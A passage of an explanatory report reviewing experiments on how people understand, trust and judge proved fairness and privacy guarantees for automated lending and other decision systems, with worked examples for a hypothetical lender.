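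Thirteen of the questions were abstract. For example, a participant might have to imagine submitting one ranking and receiving prize C, then say whether another ranking could have won them prize A. The other five were true/false questions about how to earn the most money, such as whether it is sometimes necessary to rank the most valuable prize second or lower. (It never is.)

| What the description explained | Average score on the 18 questions | Rounds in which people ranked prizes by value |
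|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing about the method | 54% | 48% |
| The usual step-by-step method | 56% | 56% |
| A longer step-by-step method, built around the prizes a person could obtain | 58% | 50% |
| The guarantee, in a plain-English version of the textbook definition | 62% | 53% |
| The guarantee, in terms of the prizes a person could obtain | 71% | 59% |

Of those who learned the usual method, 76% could work out a full set of results at the first attempt, but they scored about the same on strategyproofness as people who had learned almost nothing about the method. More than half of those who learned the usual method got all five practical questions wrong. Someone guessing would get half the answers right, so the people who got every answer wrong seem to have firmly believed that they needed to rank prizes tactically.

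In the most successful description, the system first works out a set of obtainable prizes using only the other players' rankings, then gives you whichever of these you ranked highest. Your ranking cannot change the set, so an honest ranking gets you the prize in it that you like best. These two steps convey both the guarantee and the reason for it. The longer step-by-step version used the same idea but also explained how to calculate the set, and the researchers suspect that the extra detail hid the main point.

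Part of the gap between 56% and 71% may come from practice, because people who learned about the guarantee trained on questions similar to those in the test, while people who learned the method practised calculating results. But the two groups who learned about the guarantee did almost the same exercises, so the 9-point difference between them is better evidence that the wording mattered.

The descriptions had less effect on what people did. Even with the best one, participants ranked the prizes by value in only 59% of rounds. Most participants who scored above roughly 75–80% on the test ranked them that way in nearly every round, while those with low and middling scores did so about half the time. A partial understanding of the guarantee seems to have helped little in practice. This is a correlation, so the people who understood the guarantee well may also have been more careful players.

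The same could easily happen with a fairness guarantee. A lender could teach applicants to split the data, calculate the margin of error and apply the safety test, and they might still believe the result promises each of them a fair decision. The lender would probably do better to explain what the guarantee promises and test applicants on that, leaving the calculation for those who want to check it.

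### Understanding privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is another proved guarantee, and it resembles the lender's in that it involves probabilities. It limits how much one person's data can affect the published results. An organisation achieves this by adding random noise, usually to the results or to each person's answers. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results, the method M must satisfy:

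Pr( M(D) ∈ S ) ≤ e^ε × Pr( M(D′) ∈ S )

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about an individual. The number means little to most people, so *What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, 2023) tested ways of explaining it. The study asked 963 people to imagine a staff survey on whether their manager supports them. In this scenario, they want to answer no, but the manager may retaliate and knows that everyone else will answer yes. The company adds noise to the number of "no" answers before giving it to the manager.

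Some participants saw how many of 100 possible reports would lead the manager to believe they had said no. With ε = 0.5, this was 61 if they did say no and 39 if they did not. Some of these participants also saw the odds as a grid of icons. Others saw five sample reports for each choice. Participants then answered two true/false questions, on whether saying no would make the manager more likely to suspect them, and whether it would more than double that likelihood. With ε = 0.5 the answers are "true" and "false", since 61 is more than 39 but less than twice 39.

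People who saw the odds did much better than people who saw the sample reports. Their odds of a higher score were 4.7 times as great with text alone and 7.6 times as great with the icons. They had some advantage on the test, because they could find both answers by comparing two numbers on the page. People with better numerical skills also scored higher. But none of the explanations made people feel they understood the protection significantly better than a general description that left out ε, even though that description gave readers no way of knowing how strong the protection was. The odds did make people more likely to feel they had enough information to decide how to answer the survey.

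People who saw the sample reports understood the risk less well than people who saw the odds, but were more willing to answer the survey honestly. As with the hiring rules, acceptance did not indicate understanding.

People need to understand what a differential privacy guarantee covers, as well as know ε. *I need a better description* (Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles, 2021) compares two arrangements that are both differentially private. In one common arrangement, an organisation collects everyone's true data and adds noise only to what it publishes, so a hacker, or the police with a court order, could still obtain the true data. In another, each person's device adds noise before sending anything, so the organisation never holds the true data. The paper reports two surveys with 2,424 people in total. In one of them, participants saw descriptions based on 76 that companies, public bodies,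 news outlets and academics had used. The descriptions raised people's expectations of protection in different ways, and some of those expectations would be wrong under one arrangement or the other.

*Models Matter (2024)* tested explanations designed to prevent this mistake. Labels that listed the consequences, in the style of nutrition labels, showed promise for giving people accurate expectations. Explaining only the process was not enough, and Gonczarowski and colleagues found something similar with a very different guarantee.

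### Questions for the lender's guarantee

No published study seems to have tested whether people understand a guarantee like the lender's limit on the approval gap, but these experiments suggest how to do it. The lender could first give people this statement:

*Our training procedure has at least a 95% chance of ending in one of two ways. Either it returns a model whose approval rates in groups A and B differ by no more than 10 percentage points, or it returns no model. This holds if future applicants come from the same population as our test data.*

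Asking people to repeat the 10-point limit would only show that they had read the statement. These questions require them to work out what it implies:

| Question | Answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure returned no model. Does this prove that the model it tested was unfair? | No. The data did not prove that the gap was within the limit. | The person treats a lack of proof as proof of the opposite. |
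| Could a model within the limit approve 70% of repayers in A and 84% in B? | Yes | The person confuses similar approval rates with equal opportunity. |
| Could it approve mostly men in A and mostly women in B? | Yes | The person thinks the guarantee covers groups it doesn't mention. |
| A recession halves the share of people in B who would repay. Does the guarantee still apply? | No. The gap might now be larger or smaller. | The person has overlooked the assumption about future applicants. |
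| The lender refuses someone in B who would have repaid. Has it broken its promise? | Not necessarily | The person reads a promise about groups as a promise to each applicant. |

The 95% needs a question of its own. It comes from δ, the accepted 5% risk that the procedure will return a model over the limit. A multiple-choice version could ask what the 95% means:

- 95% of applicants will receive a fair decision.
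- 95% of the models that the procedure returns are within the limit.
- If many lenders ran the procedure on their own data, at least about 95% of them would end up with a model within the limit or no model.
- I don't know.

The third answer is correct. The first is the misreading to watch for most closely, because it describes a risk about the whole model as bad luck for a small number of applicants. The second is a subtler mistake, because it leaves out the runs that return no model.

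A numerical question can separate those last two. Suppose 200 lenders run the procedure, and 120 get a model and 80 get none. How many of the 120 models could be over the limit without casting doubt on the guarantee? The right answer is about 10, because the 5% applies to all 200 runs. Someone who applies the 5% to only the 120 models will say about 6.

Researchers could also ask people to explain, in their own words, what the guarantee means for an applicant in group B who has been refused. A good answer would mention that the guarantee limits the gap between the groups but doesn't show whether this refusal was correct. An applicant deciding whether to appeal needs to know this, but probably doesn't need to be able to answer the question about 200 lenders. A regulator who approves models based on such guarantees should be able to answer both questions.

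## Does clearer presentation make people trust a system more?

Researchers often judge an explanation or a certificate by whether it makes people trust a system more. But people can trust a fairness claim more because they misunderstand it, as well as because they understand it. One applicant may trust a lender's system because she cares about the gap in approval rates and knows the guarantee limits it. Another may trust it because he mistakenly thinks 95% of applicants will get a fair decision. Both would give the same rating on a survey. Trust ratings are more informative when researchers know whether the system deserves trust, so several experiments have used models known to be biased.

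### Explaining a biased model

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) compared six displays from five popular tools for explaining a model's individual decisions. Each of 438 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning, saw one kind of display explaining a model's loan decisions in seven scenarios. The model used five facts about each applicant, including sex, and in a set of test cases it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. One scenario showed a man and a woman who differed only in sex, and the model approved just one of them. The other six showed one applicant each.

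After each scenario, participants answered three kinds of question. The comprehension questions had right answers, such as which fact mattered most to the decision. The questions on perceived bias asked, for example, whether the model was fair and whether it used potentially discriminating factors. For trust, people rated statements such as "This model is accurate" and how far they would trust the model to decide on a loan for them. The researchers added up each person's answers over the seven scenarios. The three scores have different scales, so only the numbers within a column are comparable:

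| Display | What people saw | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | A bar for each fact's influence, and the predicted probability | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | Arrows that add up to the prediction | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | The same influences in a single bar | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | A coloured table of influences | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
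| Ceteris-paribus profiles | Graphs of how the prediction would change if one fact changed | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | If-then rules with examples | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The last two displays left people to work out how much each fact mattered. People who saw them understood the model least, perceived the least bias and trusted it most. Across all participants, comprehension and trust were negatively correlated (−0.28).

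The researchers then used a mediation analysis to test whether perceived bias explained the link between better comprehension and lower trust. The method splits the link into a path through perceived bias and a path for everything else. Each extra point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias. Among people with equal comprehension, each extra point of perceived bias was associated with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives the path through perceived bias, 0.27 × −2.35 = −0.63. The other path was +0.05, indistinguishable from zero. On this analysis, people who understood the model better trusted it less because they saw more bias in it, rather than because understanding a model itself lowers trust.

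However, participants reported perceived bias and trust in the same sitting, and both are opinions. A generally suspicious person would report more bias and less trust whatever the display, which could inflate the 2.35. Kaufman and colleagues therefore recruited another 380 people for experiments in which they changed the display or the model. The table gives each effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 means a random person from the higher-scoring group would outscore a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, and an effect of 0.44 means about 62%.

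| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding exact values to the ceteris-paribus graphs | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one, in the same display | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Using a busier display instead of a simpler one, with the same biased model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

Adding exact values helped people understand the biased model, and they trusted it less. More worryingly, the busier display, which added pop-up graphs, raised trust even though the model was just as biased. Comprehension scores barely changed, so people can pass a test on how a model works and still be swayed by a chart's design.

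The fairer model was built with the Seldonian toolkit, with limits on the approval gaps by sex and age. Its accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 81.4% for the biased model. Participants saw explanations of its decisions, but the researchers do not mention telling them about any guarantee. The experiment therefore tested whether people noticed that a model was fairer, not how they reacted to a proof. It also cannot show whether clearer presentation raises trust in a fair model, because everyone saw the same clear display. Testing that would require another group who saw the fairer model through a confusing display. Some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory because its inputs included sex and age.

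Trust was more strongly related to people's own prospects than to any of these changes. In the first set of surveys, participants trusted the model 1.26 standard deviations more if they expected it to give them a loan, or if they expected a refusal and agreed with it. Part of this difference may arise because people who already trust a model expect it to treat them well. Still, a lender that surveys only the customers it has approved should expect high trust ratings, whether or not its explanations are good.

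### Accurate charts that hid discrimination

Explanations can also raise trust when they contain nothing that helps people judge fairness. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, which they need to pass to practise. It predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. Because most candidates in the data had passed, the model was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 94.8% for predicting that everyone would pass.

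The researchers randomly assigned 83 people to three groups, showed them only true information, and asked them to judge whether each of eight candidates would pass. The first group of 28 saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. The second group of 27 also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. The third group of 28 saw all of this plus charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of three similar candidates.

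| | Basic information | With accuracy statistics | With everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust score | 16.8 | 20.1 | 25.3 |
| Rating of fairness by race (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They were also more likely to follow it when it was wrong and were more satisfied with the explanation. In the group with basic information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either other group. Nobody in any group worked out the model's rule.

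The results on fairness were weaker than those on trust. The groups differed significantly in their ratings of the model's racial fairness, but not in their ratings of gender bias, overall bias or ethics. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences.

Correll and colleagues conclude that the amount of information made people trust the model, but another explanation is that some of the information was misleading. The profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which hid that the model failed every Black man. The researchers had also deliberately left out the measures that would have exposed the model. Testing a version with the same number of charts but no misleading ones would separate the two explanations. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, extra graphs raised trust a little without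 any such concealment, so quantity or complexity may well have some effect of its own.

### A fair investor or a more profitable one

Both of those studies asked people about one model at a time. A group choosing a fairness criterion has to compare options, and usually has to give something up. Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, studied a choice of this kind in three experiments with more than 1,500 people in total. Participants chose between two automated investors after seeing the average returns that each had earned for men and women. These were measured results, with no proof about future returns. A typical pair was:

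| | Return for men | Return for women | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair investor | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Biased investor | 40% | 80% | 60% |

In the first experiment, 1,326 people made 48 such choices each. The biased investor always had the higher average return. It favoured men in half of the choices and women in the other half. Overall, women chose the fair investor 48.7% of the time and men 35.9%.

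Not all of these choices reflect a concern for fairness. In the example, a man who wants only to make money should choose the fair investor, because it pays him 50% instead of 40%. When people invested for themselves, only 26% of women and 17% of men chose the fair investor if the biased one favoured their own gender, compared with 69% of women and 50% of men if it favoured the other gender. Participants had no financial reason to prefer either investor when the biased one paid their own gender the same as the fair one and paid the other gender more. These choices were the most revealing, and men chose the biased investor in 69% of them and women in 41%.

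People also chose the fair investor more often when they read the returns as text (49.8% of the time) than when they saw them as bar charts (34.8%). Gaba and colleagues suggest that written numbers make it easy to subtract one return from the other and notice the gap, whereas a bar chart draws attention to the tallest bar. Participants' explanations support this, since those who saw bar charts more often said they had picked the investor that paid their own gender most.

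The advantage of text disappeared in the second experiment. The 410 participants saw one of two formats, with eight wordings of the text or four designs of the bar chart, and the fair investor did slightly better with charts (42.7%) than with text (41.0%). The researchers say the two experiments are not comparable, because the second used only two levels of bias and the first used many. That may be right, but then nobody can assume text will favour the fairer option in a particular case. Their significance test doesn't help, because it treated thousands of computer-generated resamples of the answers as new data, which makes even a tiny difference look certain. Neither the wording of the text nor the colours and layout of the charts made much difference.

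A one-line warning had a much larger effect. In the third experiment, 209 people saw bar charts, some of which had the warning "This robot is unfair to a specific gender" above one of the investors. Without a warning, people chose the fair investor 38.0% of the time. This rose to 54.2% when the warning was on the biased investor and fell to 25.4% when it was on the fair one. Many people apparently believed the false warning even though the bars beneath it showed equal returns for men and women. Participants in these experiments had no real money at stake, which may have made them more willing to accept a label without checking it.

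### Do certification labels build trust?

Evidence is mixed on whether seals of approval, which are favourable one-line verdicts, increase trust. In *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 in Switzerland. They found that a label increased trust and willingness to use a system, especially when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could ease worries about privacy, but it was less able to address doubts about how well the system worked.

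In three experiments, Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (*Beyond Black Boxes*, 2026) also found that labels increased people's trust in a system and their intention to use it. A label that listed the principles behind it worked better than a plain one. After seeing a labelled system, people trusted unlabelled ones less. If the same happens with fairness seals, a lender without one could lose applicants' trust even if its decisions are as fair as a certified competitor's.

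*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, found that seals generally made no difference to trust, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. *Enhancing Perceived Fairness of AI-Based Personnel Selection Procedures*, an experiment with 180 people on job interviews conducted by AI, likewise found that whether applicants saw the procedure as fair depended on how trustworthy they thought the label was. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) mentions another explanation for the mixed results: labels help most when a system seems moderately trustworthy and do little when people already strongly trust or distrust it.

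People may trust a certified system without understanding what the certificate means. Thinks Strategy and Insight's *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, published by the UK government, reports that most participants needed no further information once they knew that a product had a certificate, though they wanted the issuer to be independent and expert. Such trust may be reasonable if the issuer has checked the right thing, but it can also make people less careful. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a consultancy's summary of an online study of 644 people, reports that before using a system, people trusted it more and were less vigilant if it had a certificate. Once they had used it, its reliability mattered more.

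These labels mostly stood for general standards or audits. Wischnewski and colleagues also asked about seals for mathematically verified systems. Participants wanted verification the most, even though they understood these seals the least. People may therefore ask for a proof without knowing what it would show.

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* tested how people react to such a proof. In an online experiment, the researchers asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could give any part of it to an adviser to invest. One group had a human adviser. The other groups had the same automated adviser. One was told nothing about its quality, one was told that its processes were certified, and one was told that its correct functioning, including its use of clients' risk preferences, was formally verified, which mathematicians would recognise as a claim of proof.

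| Automated adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | How well people felt they understood it (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Formally verified | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |

The proof did not increase trust. It made people feel that they understood the adviser better, but the researchers did not test whether they did. The median investment was higher, which the researchers take as a hint that a proof might affect behaviour without affecting stated trust, but the differences in investment were not statistically significant. Because people's answers varied widely, the true effect of verification on the average investment could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about €3,000 to a rise of about €12,000.

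Participants then learned how their imaginary investment had turned out. Those whose adviser had gained 10% a year trusted it much more than those whose adviser had lost 3% a year (by 1.25 standard deviations), even though participants were told that market conditions had contributed to the result. Loan applicants may likewise judge a lender's system by whether it approves them and pay little attention to its proof of fairness.

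### Showing the lender's guarantee to a group

Suppose the lender shows staff, regulators and applicants' representatives a chart of its candidate model's approval rates, 46% of applicants in A and 42% in B, with a seal that reads "Fairness guaranteed". Both the chart and the seal could be accurate if the criterion is demographic parity with a 10-point limit. But the model also approves 70% of repayers in A and 84% in B. The chart doesn't show this 14-point difference, which matters to anyone who cares about equal opportunity, and the seal might discourage them from asking about it. Adding the sample size, the margin of error and the name of the university that developed the method would make the presentation more impressive but still wouldn't show the difference.

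The wording could also influence the group. "At least a 95% chance of staying within the limit, or of returning no model" means the same as "up to a 5% chance of returning a model that breaks the limit", but the second version may prompt more questions. Gaba and colleagues found little difference between wordings, but the wordings they tested described past returns, not the risk that a promise would fail.

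No published experiment seems to have varied the wording, charts or seal of a proved fairness guarantee. The robo-advisor experiment showed people a proof, but it concerned investment preferences rather than fairness between groups. Kaufman and colleagues used a model from a Seldonian tool but didn't show people its guarantee. The findings in this section are therefore reasons for caution, but they can't be used to predict what the lender's group would do.

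In the meantime, the lender could present every candidate model in the same format, with approval rates for repayers next to those for all applicants, and ask the comprehension questions before asking people how much they trust the system. Researchers could test whether a seal informs people or merely persuades them with a simple experiment. They could ask participants which kind of gap worries them most, then give half of them a guarantee that limits that gap and the other half a guarantee that limits a different one. Within each group, some participants would see a seal and others would not. If the seal raised trust equally in both groups, the extra trust would not be evidence that the guarantee had helped.

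## What do affected people ask of a decision system?

A fairness guarantee helps affected people only if it covers something they care about. To learn what they care about, some researchers have asked members of the public how they would judge an imaginary system, and others have talked to people who live or work under real ones. The answers concern outcome fairness (who receives which decision) and procedural fairness (how an organisation reaches its decisions, including which facts it uses and whether it listens to people). None of these studies asked about a proved guarantee.

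### Choosing groups, metrics and limits

In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked 30 members of the public with no training in AI to define fairness for a credit-rating model, a job that specialists usually do. In sessions of nearly two hours each, participants explored a model that used 20 facts about a person to rate their credit as good or bad. They chose the facts on which the model should not discriminate, picked a fairness metric for each, and said how far the model could depart from a perfect score and still be fair. They could use eight standard metrics or describe their own. The scores they saw came from testing the model, which had no correction for bias, on 200 people from an old German dataset.

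The law protects two of the 20 facts, age and gender, and specialists who use this dataset often treat whether someone is a foreign worker as protected too. Participants chose about six facts each. Of the 26 people whose answers the researchers analysed, 25 combined protected facts with others, such as whether the applicant had given a telephone number.

| Fact about the applicant | People who chose it (of 26) | A metric they often chose for it | Average limit |
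|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 21 | A rule of their own | – |
| Foreign worker | 21 | Equalized odds | 3.2% |
| Age | 20 | Counterfactual fairness | 6.0% |
| Telephone | 15 | Counterfactual fairness | 4.75% |
| Dependants | 12 | Equal approval rates among people alike in some relevant way, such as savings | 3.5% |
| Purpose of the loan | 10 | A rule of their own | – |

Many participants objected to the use of a fact about a person because it seemed to have nothing to do with repaying a loan. This explains why they chose counterfactual fairness more often than any other metric. The study used a simple version that changes one fact about a person, leaves the rest alone and checks whether the decision changes. Nobody chose demographic parity, although the four-fifths rule relies on it. Twenty people used different metrics for different facts, whereas specialists often apply one metric to everything.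 Ten people changed their ranking of the facts after working with the metrics, so an organisation that consults people should not treat their first answers as final.

Most of the limits were below 6%, while specialists commonly allow 10% or 20%. But participants did not see how many loans or correct decisions a strict limit would sacrifice, because the software did not rebuild the model. It is also hard to prove that a model meets a strict limit. To guarantee equalized odds for foreign workers within 3.2 percentage points, using the Hoeffding test described earlier, a lender would need about 9,900 repayers and 9,900 defaulters from each group, even if the measured gap were zero. The whole German dataset has 1,000 people. The average participant also asked for about five criteria, and a lender that wanted 95% confidence in all five together would have to aim for 99% in each, which takes even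 more data.

Each average in the table comes from three to six people, and the limits for people's own rules ranged from 0.5% to 40%. Luo and colleagues suggest that people could negotiate such differences, for instance through a procedure called EARN.

The researchers excluded four people from the analysis for judging fairness by which facts the model should use rather than by how its decisions affected different groups. They also dropped some answers from three others who wanted certain facts removed. The study therefore provides a lot of evidence about outcome fairness, but it can't show how many people care more about procedure.

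### Criteria that people wrote themselves

A follow-up study made room for both kinds of fairness. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asked 18 people to write criteria for a credit model built on the same data. Participants first described fairness in their own words. A researcher then explained the eight standard metrics, and participants built their criteria on screen, or on paper if the software could not express them. They wrote 47 in total:

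| Kind of criterion | Number of criteria | People who wrote one |
|---|---|---|
| One standard metric | 15 | 8 |
| Several standard metrics combined | 8 | 6 |
| A new measure of outcomes | 6 | 5 |
| A rule about how the model uses facts | 18 | 12 |

By the researchers' count, participants defined 32 of the 47 criteria themselves. Specialists already knew some of these. Three of the six outcome measures that participants added were the false-negative rate, the share of creditworthy people whom the model rates as bad risks. This rate was not among the eight metrics on offer, so participants arrived at it independently.

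Twelve of the 18 people wrote rules about procedure. Ten of their 18 rules said that the model must not use certain facts. The software had no option for this, so participants can't have got the idea from its menus. But they had studied a list of the model's facts before writing their rules, which may have encouraged them to think about fairness in terms of which facts a model uses.

One participant wanted unskilled workers with good credit to have the same chance of a good rating as people with good credit in other jobs. This is equal opportunity applied to a group that discrimination law does not usually name. With a limit of five percentage points, chosen here for illustration, the criterion becomes:

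g(model) = |Pr(approved | would repay, unskilled) − Pr(approved | would repay, other job)| − 0.05

Suppose the held-out records contain 200 unskilled repayers and 800 other repayers, and the model approves 154 and 640 of them. The approval rates are 77% and 80%, so g is 0.03 − 0.05 = −0.02 and the model meets the criterion on these records. For future applicants, the Hoeffding margins are 10.5 points for the unskilled group and 5.2 for the others, so the gap could be as large as 19 points. A Seldonian algorithm would return "No Solution Found". The participant's wish is easy to express as a formula, but a small lender may never have enough unskilled applicants to prove that its model satisfies it.

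Rules about procedure can be easier to verify. Another participant wanted the model to use credit history and savings, ignore gender and age, and rely on credit history more than on anything else. The model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results, so the rule becomes a set of conditions on the weights:

- w(credit history) ≠ 0 and w(savings) ≠ 0
- w(gender) = 0 and w(age) = 0
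- w(credit history) > every other weight

Anyone who can see the weights can check these conditions exactly, with no sample of applicants and no 5% risk of error. For the last condition, the lender would have to put all the facts on a common scale before comparing their weights, because weights depend on units. Recording savings in thousands of euros instead of euros makes the weight 1,000 times larger without changing any decision.

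Requiring more than one fairness criterion can rule out familiar ways of correcting bias. One person wanted predictions to stay the same if an applicant's gender were changed, and wanted women and men to receive good ratings at the same rate. A lender could equalize the rates by setting a separate approval threshold for each gender, but then some applicants would get a different decision if their gender were different. To meet both requirements, the lender would have to change how the model uses other facts.

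Participants in this study were less strict, with most limits between 0% and 20%. Two rejected a single fixed limit, and some required only a certain number of their criteria to hold. Participants averaged 89% on a ten-question test of fairness concepts at the end. People scored much lower in the surveys by Saha and colleagues, but those surveys used different questions, and participants in this study had spent about 95 minutes with a researcher.

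Participants in both credit studies never learned how the model would rate them. The researchers designed the studies this way because people tend to call a system fair when it favours them. This makes the answers less self-interested, but it also means that nobody was answering as a person who had just been refused a loan.

### Human judgement, accuracy and privacy

*People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey on whether people want an automated system at all. Each of the 777 participants, all in the United States, considered one of four imaginary decisions. They rated how acceptable it would be for an employee to assess the risk involved, and how acceptable it would be for an automated system to do so.

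| Decision | Found human assessment acceptable | Found automated assessment acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Mortgage interest rate | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Medical insurance premium | 49.0% | 48.0% |
| Length of a prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |

People significantly preferred human assessment in every scenario except insurance, but fewer than half accepted it for prison sentences or insurance premiums. In their comments, they worried about employees' prejudices, moods and sales targets, and many thought software would be faster and more consistent. They valued humans' ability to see why a record might mislead. One participant wrote of prisoners that "People can change, and patterns can be broken". Another pointed out that young adults, immigrants and gig workers may not have had time to build a credit history.

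Members of minority groups were less willing than others to accept automated assessment for prison sentences. This difference may be due to chance, though it would matter a great deal if it were real. It was one of only two significant results among roughly two dozen comparisons between kinds of participant, and about one significant result would be expected by chance alone.

The survey also asked people to choose between accuracy and avoiding bias, and between 68% and 80% chose accuracy, depending on the scenario. In the hiring scenario, the biased system favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct, while the unbiased one gave every applicant a "highly incorrect" chance of being hired. Few people would choose a system that is wrong about everyone, and hair colour doesn't have the history of discrimination that race does. Real trade-offs can also be much milder, as in Kaufman and colleagues'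 experiment, where the fairer loan model was only slightly less accurate than the biased one. The survey therefore doesn't show that the public would accept racial bias for a small gain in accuracy.

Participants' comments help explain what they meant by fairness. They thought it unfair for a low-risk customer to pay too much because of a mistake, whatever the customer's group, and that leaked information could lead to discrimination. They also feared that staff would tamper with a system to penalise certain people or raise premiums, and many considered this worse than bias in the data because it would be deliberate. When they had to choose between preventing manipulation and preventing bias, 67% chose preventing manipulation in the mortgage scenario, 60% in the prison scenario and 55% in the insurance scenario. Opinion on hiring was almost evenly split.

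The choice between privacy and fairness depended more on the scenario. Most people put fairness first for hiring (76%) and prison sentences (63%), but 60% put privacy first for mortgages. However, the secret at risk also differed: a criminal record in hiring, a prisoner's wealth in sentencing, and membership of a minority group in mortgages. Some participants thought an employer ought to know about a criminal record anyway, so their answers may reflect the type of information more than the type of decision.

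A fairness guarantee doesn't cover privacy or protection against tampering, and Bosri and colleagues note that these aims can conflict. For example, differential privacy can reduce a model's accuracy more for minority groups than for others. A lender that advertises separate guarantees of privacy and fairness should prove that the same model satisfies both.

### Does the cause of a gap matter?

People may judge the same gap differently depending on where they think it comes from. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, tested this with 85 people and an imaginary system for detecting cancer in patients of two races. Participants learned how accurate a model would be if its developers trained it on each race separately, and sometimes how much data there was for each. They then rated the fairness of three possible final systems. If the separate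 models were 88% accurate for race A and 78% for race B, the options were:

| Final system | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Equal, at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Unequal, as in the separate models | 88% | 78% |

Participants rated equal systems as fairer when the separate models were equally accurate or when they didn't know the models' accuracy. When the separate models differed in accuracy, the unequal system received the highest average rating. It rated clearly higher than the equal system at the average level, but its advantage over the equal system at the higher level was less certain. That advantage is also puzzling, since raising B to 88% would help patients in B and harm nobody. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants judged the final system by how far it departed from the separate models.

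Participants' preferences also depended on how much data each group had. They had no clear favourite among the three systems when the more accurate group also had more data, but more clearly preferred to keep the accuracy gap when the group with more data still had lower accuracy. This fits the idea that people will accept a gap caused by a harder medical problem but have doubts about one caused by poor data collection.

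Applying this to lending is risky. Participants never saw differences in underlying rates. The study varied the models' accuracy as a stand-in, so we can't tell from it whether people would accept a lender approving a smaller share of group B because fewer people there would repay. Most participants also had some technical training. Of the 380 people who started the survey, the researchers kept only the 85 who finished it and passed checks for attention and consistency.

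### Families in the child welfare system

People with experience of real institutions tend to raise a wider range of issues. US child welfare agencies investigate reports of abuse and neglect and can place children in foster care. Some use predictive risk models to help staff decide which families to investigate. For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly parents and caseworkers with first-hand experience of the system. Some had both worked for an agency and been investigated themselves.

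Of the 32 people who answered a survey question, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes and five agreed. Many parents said that agencies punish poor families instead of helping them, and that a model would bring more families under surveillance. One mother called a domestic violence hotline for help, and the agency investigated her and removed her child.

Some of their demands resemble those of the credit participants. Ten people wanted models to leave out demographic data and zip codes. One parent said it was unfair to treat her as a likely risk because her neighbours had open cases. Others wanted models tested for racial bias before launch and regularly afterwards. One participant warned that these tests could mislead, because racial disparities might shrink while individual families suffered more.

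Workshop participants also questioned what the data measured. The head of a private agency argued that six past cases show the system failed to help a family six times, and added, "It doesn't tell us anything about the people." A guarantee based on error rates would have the same problem here as with undiagnosed diabetes, because agencies can rarely observe abuse or neglect directly, so the models predict a recorded event instead. Participants wanted models to include data on caseworkers, reporters and services, and to account for what families do well.

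Participants also wanted families to have a say in policy, data and technology, and several opposed full automation. Many suggested spending the money on other things, such as smaller caseloads, better training and direct payments to families. Some wanted to abolish the child welfare system, but not all of them opposed predictive models. Two child welfare professionals wanted to abolish the agency and keep the models. One parent wanted to abolish the models but reform the agency.

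Stapleton and colleagues recruited 13 people through an organisation for affected parents and most of the others through personal contacts, so critics of the system may have been more likely to take part. We therefore can't use the figures to estimate how common each view is. But the critics included caseworkers and administrators, who might have been expected to defend their agencies. The workshops were also independent of any agency, and the researchers asked whether predictive models should exist at all. In an earlier study, which a child welfare agency helped to run, Anna Brown and colleagues asked about particular design choices and recommended more transparency and better communication. Participants in the later workshops did not ask for transparency. When one administrator suggested replacing the label "high risk" with "high need", others replied that what mattered was who applied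 the label and what the agency then did.

### Job seekers

Software can also keep job seekers from reaching the people who might hire or help them. In *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), blind and partially sighted people said instant rejections made them feel that a few missing keywords had erased their whole career. One doubted that many blind applicants ever reach a human being. An employer could reject blind and sighted applicants at the same rate without addressing these complaints.

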